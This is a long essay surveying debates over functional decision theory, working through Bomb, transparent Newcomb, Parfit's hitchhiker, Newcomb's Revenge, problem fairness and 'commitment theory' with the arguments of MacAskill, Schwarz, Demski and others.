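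After reading the note, she knows that Left means death and that Right costs $100. CDT and EDT agents take Right. An FDT agent uses the prior, the probabilities that held before she observed anything. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. If her function outputs "Right", she pays $100 whatever the predictor did. If it outputs "Left", she burns only if the predictor made a mistake, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × D dollars. Left is better as long as D is less than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion), so on any ordinary valuation of her life, she takes Left, the box with the bomb.

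MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of every option's payoff should take the option with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, since an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. One might object that a rational agent is never completely certain about the world. MacAskill replies that she is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that he could write a similar principle for agents who are almost certain.

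In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn accepts that FDT recommends Left and thinks this is right. An agent who would take Left sees the bomb in only one of every trillion trillion cases, and in the rest she keeps both her life and her $100.

A commenter beneath MacAskill's critique suspected that Bomb exploits a bias against tiny risks of death. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although that is a good bet. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The fine makes the case less gruesome, but the FDT agent would still knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. The bias also doesn't seem to explain the reaction to Bomb, because an agent who has read the note isn't facing a tiny risk of death.

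Another commenter remarked that an agent who sees the bomb probably has false information about the predictor. This point matters more in practice. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the predictor was a fraud who would have put the bomb in Left anyway. The expected loss from "Left" is then about a millionth of D, and an FDT agent takes Right if dying is worse for her than losing $100 million. So a real person who followed FDT might well survive. But MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubt, just as Schwarz can make his blackmailer more reliable.

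### Judging a choice by the prior

Demski defended the verdict by appealing to UDT, which judges policies by the prior more explicitly than FDT does. Demski added that anyone describing a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process. MacAskill starts his story when the bomb is already in the box, but he also gives the predictor's failure rate, which implies that the agent would nearly always have found no bomb there.

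We can picture such a problem as a tree for a single player, with a branch for each possible event and each choice she might make. Game theorists often require a plan to be best from every point in the tree onwards, including points she is very unlikely to reach. CDT's advice in Bomb meets that requirement. A UDT agent drops it and picks the plan that is best from the start of the tree. Demski mainly aimed to show that FDT's choice is best by at least one coherent standard, even if critics reject that standard.

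Demski had proposed this standard in comments on a draft, and MacAskill replied with an example about sandwiches. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Judged by her prior expectations, avocado is the better choice, yet she should obviously take hummus.

Demski answered that a policy can tell her to do different things after different observations. Suppose there was a 70% chance that she would prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth $10 to her and the other $4. Under the prior, "always take avocado" has an expected value of $8.20, while "take whichever I turn out to like" has an expected value of $10, so she takes the hummus. This seems to me to answer the example completely, since nobody is predicting what she will eat. Judging policies by the prior gives unusual advice only when what happens in one branch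 depends on what she would do in another.

The standard is harder to justify in those unusual cases. Demski compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, compared MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But unlike the passengers, who can't get off in mid-air, the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

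Vaniver had a better example, in which the agent also has a choice left. A good predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. She receives $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but the predictor pays out only if he expects that she would pay if she lost. An agent who would pay gains $0.50 on average, and one who wouldn't gains nothing. Once she has lost, she is certain that paying will leave her $1 poorer and bring her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the dollar. An agent who follows the principle therefore can't profit from the bet if the predictor reads her correctly. Vaniver still thought that moving from considering only an act's effects to considering every branch needed a more compelling justification than its defenders had given.

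Other commenters pointed out that the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays the driver, because she is already safe in the city. One of them, Zvi, was "deeply confused" that anyone who took decision theory seriously could accept the principle. The comparison is a problem for readers who would pay the driver and take Right in Bomb, but not for a philosopher who thinks paying the driver is irrational too.

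The hitchhiker may also owe the driver something for saving her life. A commenter called D proposed a case without any such debt, which Schwarz then refined. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she has no way to make him pay. She convinces him that she gave him $20 instead of $10 because she had worked out on Monday that FDT would require him to return the $9, and this amused her. If Fred follows FDT he returns the money, since $11 is better than the $10 he would otherwise have received. I suspect most people would find it easier to keep Alice's $9 than to cheat the driver, although FDT treats the two cases alike.

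### Could she be the simulation?

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees in Bomb, and one commenter pointed out that the answer depends on it. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, because that is free and safe. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to a bomb played no part in the prediction, so even a UDT agent takes Right. The troubling verdict, that she should take Left despite the bomb, arises only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

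In that version, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. The commenter thought this argument works, at least for humans, who plausibly have such values. UDT can't accommodate these values, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". An agent who follows UDT must care what happens to the real person even if she is the simulation.

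Someone replied that even a selfish agent would want to commit herself to Left before she opened her eyes. That is true, but she made no such commitment, and the first commenter didn't see how to show that she would be wrong to take Right once she had opened them. Dai, who devised UDT, has also said that the theory doesn't fit selfish values, and that this seems to explain why many people find its advice counterintuitive. But Dai is not satisfied with telling selfish agents to use CDT, because they would have a reason to modify themselves to stop using it as soon as they could.

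Bentham's Bulldog used a similar argument against defenders of FDT who say that the agent might be the simulation. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and the agent knows that she is conscious. Even if she were the simulation, a self-interested agent would have no reason to care about the person outside it. One reply to the post was that if she can tell herself apart from the simulation in this way, and the difference affects what she does, the simulation won't predict her well. Its author also rejected the selfish values and, as a simulation, would want the person outside to be happy.

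The same commenter gave an example of how such values can lead an agent to act against her earlier wishes. Someone copies her, and then one copy must choose between having one scoop of ice cream and giving the other copy two. Before the copying, she has an even chance of being either copy. She expects half a scoop if the chooser is selfish and one scoop if the chooser is generous, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. Once she knows that she is the chooser, she takes the scoop for herself. Selfish agents would therefore want to bind themselves in advance, but it doesn't follow that one who failed to do so is making a mistake when she takes the scoop.

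### What can the intuitions settle?

Schwarz also called FDT's advice insane in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her clone, where FDT tells her to cooperate. In a later exchange with Heighn, he withdrew the word for this case, calling the case tricky because it is a form of Newcomb's problem. He still thinks she should defect, and he still finds FDT's advice in his other cases insane.

He also bet that most people would agree with him about Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent boxes. Neither he nor Heighn cited a survey, and other participants' reactions were mixed. Even Bentham's Bulldog grants that many people find it intuitive to take one box when both are transparent. A commenter on MacAskill's critique had the intuition that the agent in Bomb should take the bomb.

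Some of the resistance may come from presenting these verdicts as a theory of rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that people would find the same recommendations easier to accept if they thought of them as cooperating with their past selves. That seems plausible for the hitchhiker, who made the driver a promise. It helps less in Bomb, where the agent made no promise. A reader who wants to pay the driver and also take Right could say that the promise makes the difference, but an FDT agent can't, because she would take Left with or without a promise.

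Cases like these can therefore show people that their judgements conflict, but they can't refute someone who is willing to take Left. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict, but he thinks a counterintuitive theory needs better arguments than an intuitive one. Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the argument that FDT agents end up with more utility.

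## Do agents who follow the theory end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. In the transparent Newcomb problem, CDT and EDT agents almost always find box B empty and FDT agents almost always find it full, so FDT seems to win. They add that everyone should be glad if a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. If some other theory were correct, they say, a loving parent would have to hide the decision theory textbooks in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse.

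They limit their claim about FDT's success to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes cases such as a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, since no theory can protect its followers from such treatment. They couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival, but they also had no formal test of fairness. They mention a game in which players are punished for acting as a copy of an FDT agent would. An FDT agent always loses this game, although players are punished only for what they do in it. They think a CDT agent should have to play against a copy of herself instead, but they couldn't turn this into a general rule.

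### Three ways to keep score

Whether FDT agents do better with the transparent boxes depends on which agents we compare. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the payoffs are:

| | FDT agent | CDT or EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sees that box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone who plays | $990,010 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent never gets less than an FDT agent who sees the same contents in box B. Her average payoff is far lower only because she rarely finds box B full.

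Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thinks it is more informative to compare agents across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. James, the commenter who had challenged him over Blackmail, compared thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. He claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

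We could also compare what agents earn over a lifetime. If an agent keeps meeting the transparent boxes, following FDT earns her an extra $979,010 each time, on average. If she never meets a good predictor, it earns her nothing extra, and if her neighbours burn followers of FDT at the stake, as MacAskill imagines, she would do better with any other theory. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent should consider how its dispositions affect the problems it will face. But to do this, the engineer has to know what sort of world the agent will live in.

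*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) scores theories in this way for the ordinary Newcomb problem, and includes agents who two-box only some of the time. Suppose an agent becomes one percentage point more likely to two-box. She gains $10 on average from box A, but loses more than that if the chance that box B is empty rises by more than 0.001 percentage points. If the predictor's response is always weaker than this, CDT is the best theory to hold. If it is always stronger, the best theory is one that always one-boxes. So one-boxers can end up richer even when the predictor is poor, provided that the predictions respond to what kind of agent is choosing.

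### What makes a problem fair?

The definition of a fair problem relies on the word "depends", and Schwarz asked what kind of dependence Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. If they meant that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If they meant that the outcome would change had the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B. Schwarz could vaguely see a third reading on which FDT agents get more in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

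A variant of the smoking lesion supports him. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a chain of four problems. The first is the usual smoking lesion, which affects the agent's desires. In the second, the lesion affects her decision rule. The third is a Newcomb problem with the same prediction for every participant, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who one-boxes in the fourth has to say at which problem they start to disagree with CDT.

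Suppose the lesion makes everyone who has it follow a rule that recommends smoking, and everyone without it refrains. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smokers then average $11,000 and refrainers $990,000, the same as two-boxers and one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent still smokes. So a defender of FDT can't appeal to averages alone. She has to say that averages count only where the outcome depends on the agent's decision in FDT's sense, and a causal decision theorist can insist on a different sense of dependence.

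Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards everyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. Even a CDT agent who does so by mistake gets the reward. The predictor would be rewarding a procedure if she rewarded people for choosing the alphabetically first option, but only if they chose it because it came first. This explains why the problem seems fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, but a CDT agent can still say that she would gain nothing by taking one box once the prediction has been made.

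Demski thought the paper had "dropped the ball" here, and suggested a more precise version of the claim. A decision tree for a single player can't represent an unfair problem, and in any such tree UDT's policy has the highest expected utility by the prior. This makes the claim clear and true, but only for people who already accept evaluation by the prior, which MacAskill doesn't.

### Newcomb's Revenge

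Schwarz asks in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* whether we should all turn ourselves into one-boxers in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. He replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here. If the demon is right, someone who would one-box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, and someone who would two-box leaves with $1,001,000.

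If the demon and the original predictor are both right 99% of the time, a one-boxing disposition is worth $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs $980,000 in the Revenge. Whether the disposition makes an agent richer therefore depends almost entirely on which problem the agent is more likely to meet. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched and calls them "completely analogous".

Yudkowsky and Soares had already described nearly the same case in 2017. They set it aside as unfair because it punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Their objection has some force. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem can win the million by being predictably disposed to one-box in that problem, whereas her behaviour in the Revenge makes no difference to the demon. Schwarz has therefore not found a fair problem in which FDT loses. But he was asking whether we would do better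 as one-boxers, and an agent loses just as much money when the problem is unfair. The parents in the story would presumably want to know about every problem their daughter is likely to face, so excluding unfair problems doesn't protect the argument about her.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT by arguing that the Revenge works only if the demon's simulation of the agent believes it faces the original problem. An FDT agent who knew the Revenge was coming would two-box in both the simulation and the real choice, and collect $1,001,000. The reply also introduces Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in the original problem. Here an FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. If we give the Revenge and the Apology equal weight, they cancel out, and FDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem remains.

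That seems a good answer to Schwarz's remark that nobody knows which problem they are more likely to face, as long as we have no idea. But the equal weights are an assumption about the world, and someone who knew that vengeful demons were common would have to drop it.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that cases in which FDT agents do worse are rare. In the commenter's view, people decide all the time whether to trust somebody based on her character, and trustworthy people get more offers. These decisions have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and hardly anyone pays people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz had conceded in 2018 that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But he replied to the commenter that real people also care about others, integrity and reputation, so the everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems for them.

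FDT also may not give the desired advice in everyday cases. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver who had rescued her from the desert, because the driver reads her face, which is correlated with her decision, but doesn't run her algorithm. Others thought a human could predict her well enough for FDT to recommend paying. Until someone says what subjunctive dependence is, nobody can be sure how often FDT gives the desired advice in these cases.

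### Good agents and right acts

MacAskill thinks the argument from utility conflates questions that moral philosophers distinguish. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he uses the term "evaluative focal point" for the kind of thing a theory evaluates. This can be acts, characters, motives, dispositions, sets of rules or decision procedures, and the best disposition won't always lead to the best act.

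He also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the standard of success is checkmating the other player's king, but a player who thought about nothing else would probably lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more of it if she simply tries to be honest and kind.

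MacAskill finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper. Most often, they seem to ask which theory would earn an agent the most over her lifetime if she used it to make decisions. That question is about decision procedures, while CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so MacAskill concludes that "FDT is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". He adds that the best procedure wouldn't be any of the three, because no human brain could do the calculations all day, and that he is glad to use rough rules himself.

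He thinks the daughter example doesn't help FDT much either. If his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT, presumably because that would suggest she lacked the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would be "great news" to hear about a daughter, but they reject EDT because its followers choose acts for their value as news.

FDT's defenders don't accept this description of their theory. Demski replied that FDT has a good focal point of its own, the output of the agent's algorithm for a given input. Yudkowsky said much the same in a 2026 comment to Schmied, a writer on decision theory. So FDT competes with CDT, since the two theories give different advice about the same choice to an agent facing two full boxes. MacAskill's objection works better against the argument from utility, because the fact that one kind of agent gets rich doesn't show that each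 of that agent's acts is right.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post of August 2025, denies that we can praise one-boxers and still recommend two-boxing, because one-boxers are simply the people who one-box. The author relies on the point that an agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and illustrates it with an example. Suppose a coin is tossed and she wakes in one of two identical rooms, with a box in front of her that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take the box, because it is worth $4,950 on average. It would be silly to ask whether she should take it given tails, since she can't tell how the coin landed.

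The author is right that nobody can be a reliable one-boxer and also usually two-box, but MacAskill can accept this and say that a good disposition sometimes produces a wrong act, just as an honest person may tell a truth that does only harm. The argument about the two rooms helps CDT as much as FDT. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* noticed that a CDT agent who thinks she may be the simulation has an ordinary causal reason to one-box, since the predictor will fill the real box B according to what she does. Another commenter proposed a predictor that studies her brain without simulating her. She then has no reason to think she is a simulation, but FDT still advises her to one-box.

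### Would a correct theory recommend itself?

Demski also replied to MacAskill that CDT and EDT agents, if asked to choose a decision procedure for later problems, would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. In Demski's view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. MacAskill's distinctions clarify this argument but don't refute it.

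Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to become a different sort of agent. But FDT's supporters aren't the only ones who expect a theory to endorse itself. *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), a paper in *Theory and Decision*, treats it as a flaw if a theory recommends against its own ways of picking an option. The standard version of expected utility theory, due to Leonard Savage, doesn't have this flaw. But Savage assumed that an agent's choice doesn't affect the state of the world, and it is unclear how to apply that assumption to a predictor.

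A CDT agent wouldn't install quite FDT, either. If a predictor scanned her on Monday and she rewrites herself on Tuesday, she has no causal reason to one-box for that predictor, only for predictors who scan her later. People on LessWrong call the theory she would install "Son-of-CDT", and Yudkowsky says that it loses every race to commit first. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, since no predictor has been accurate enough about their earlier selves.

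Self-endorsement is rather weak evidence that a theory is correct. Someone who follows the rule "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and never give up this rule" will always choose to keep it. An FDT agent keeps FDT because the theory does well by its own method of working out what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this stability only for fair problems. CDT's failure to endorse itself does show that its followers could gain by changing. Whether that counts against CDT depends on whether the best procedure must always produce the right act, which MacAskill denies.

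### Getting the benefits without FDT

The critics have their own explanations of why it is good to be trustworthy or hard to blackmail. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different values. In his prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her clone get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the agent minds her clone's years as much as her own, she never does worse by staying silent. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. In Blackmail, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so blackmailers who know this leave her alone.

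Heighn objects that changing the agent's values changes the problem, because the original question was what a selfish agent should do. James similarly objected under Schwarz's post that we could no longer separate an agent's goals from her strategy, and would have no standard for comparing decision theories. That is right if we want to know whether a selfish agent should cooperate. But Schwarz was explaining why evolution or an engineer might produce cooperative agents without FDT, so he may choose their values. His solution has a drawback, since a proud agent also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everybody regardless of what they would do, and is ruined for nothing, whereas an FDT agent would pay him.

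An agent could also bind herself to a plan, so that she later carries it out without making a new decision. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent needs this ability. If she learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, she should bind herself to one-box. She will then one-box, but Schwarz wouldn't say that she rationally decides to when the time comes. Most people can't reliably bind themselves, even to a small task like washing the dishes tomorrow.

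MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, in which we judge acts, dispositions and everything else separately by their expected consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act, while the right disposition is to cooperate, if others can detect that disposition or will deal with the agent again. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the act of cooperating is irrational and the disposition to cooperate is rational. Demski was puzzled that MacAskill could accept this and still see no sense in which FDT earns more. If we may judge anything by its consequences, we may also judge an algorithm's output that way, and "Left" is the best output in Bomb. MacAskill could agree and still say that taking Left is the wrong act.

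Two older theories come closer to FDT because they judge an act by the disposition behind it. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements with people who are similarly disposed, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. Fisher's disposition-based theory adds a "critical point", as a commenter explained to Schmied. The agent acts on the disposition that an ideally rational version of herself would adopt, knowing only what she knew at that point. If the critical point comes before a coin toss, for example, she may have to pay for a bet that she now knows she has lost. Schwarz reasonably faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not discussing these theories, since Gauthier and Fisher had already faced the question of why a good disposition should make each act rational. Philosophers still debate that question. Andreou's *Commitment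 and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences, including some that start from the benefits of a deliberative procedure.

### Commitment theory

In July 2026, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed a compromise between FDT and CDT. Since everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can be beneficial, Schmied argues that we should make one "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to. Someone who makes this commitment follows FDT's advice in practice but can still accept CDT's account of what is "rational". Unlike an ordinary promise, the commitment also covers situations she never thought of.

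The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions. In his view, CDT is about the rational act and FDT is about the rational algorithm, and the two can conflict just as act and rule utilitarianism do. This is close to MacAskill's view. Schmied disagreed, because FDT's proponents claim that the odd-looking act is the correct one. Yudkowsky rejected both readings as common misunderstandings.

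Dai objected for another reason in the discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He wrote that he cares more about winning the argument over what "rational" means than about making FDT's advice palatable. He still hopes for an account on which we should always do what is rational and never have to force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, but also thinks the proposal fails as a full account. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied's summary of a series of posts, treats the proposal as a starting point and argues that the complete view needs metaphysical commitments.

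The proposal mostly restates MacAskill's distinction in terms that FDT's supporters may find friendlier. It could settle the dispute for people who only want to know what sort of agent to become, although the Revenge is a problem for them too, since a demon could punish anyone who had made the great commitment. It leaves open whether an agent who is looking at the bomb still has a reason to keep her commitment. One reader was willing to give up a few hundred dollars for a past self, but said "my past self is on his own" if keeping the commitment meant burning to death.
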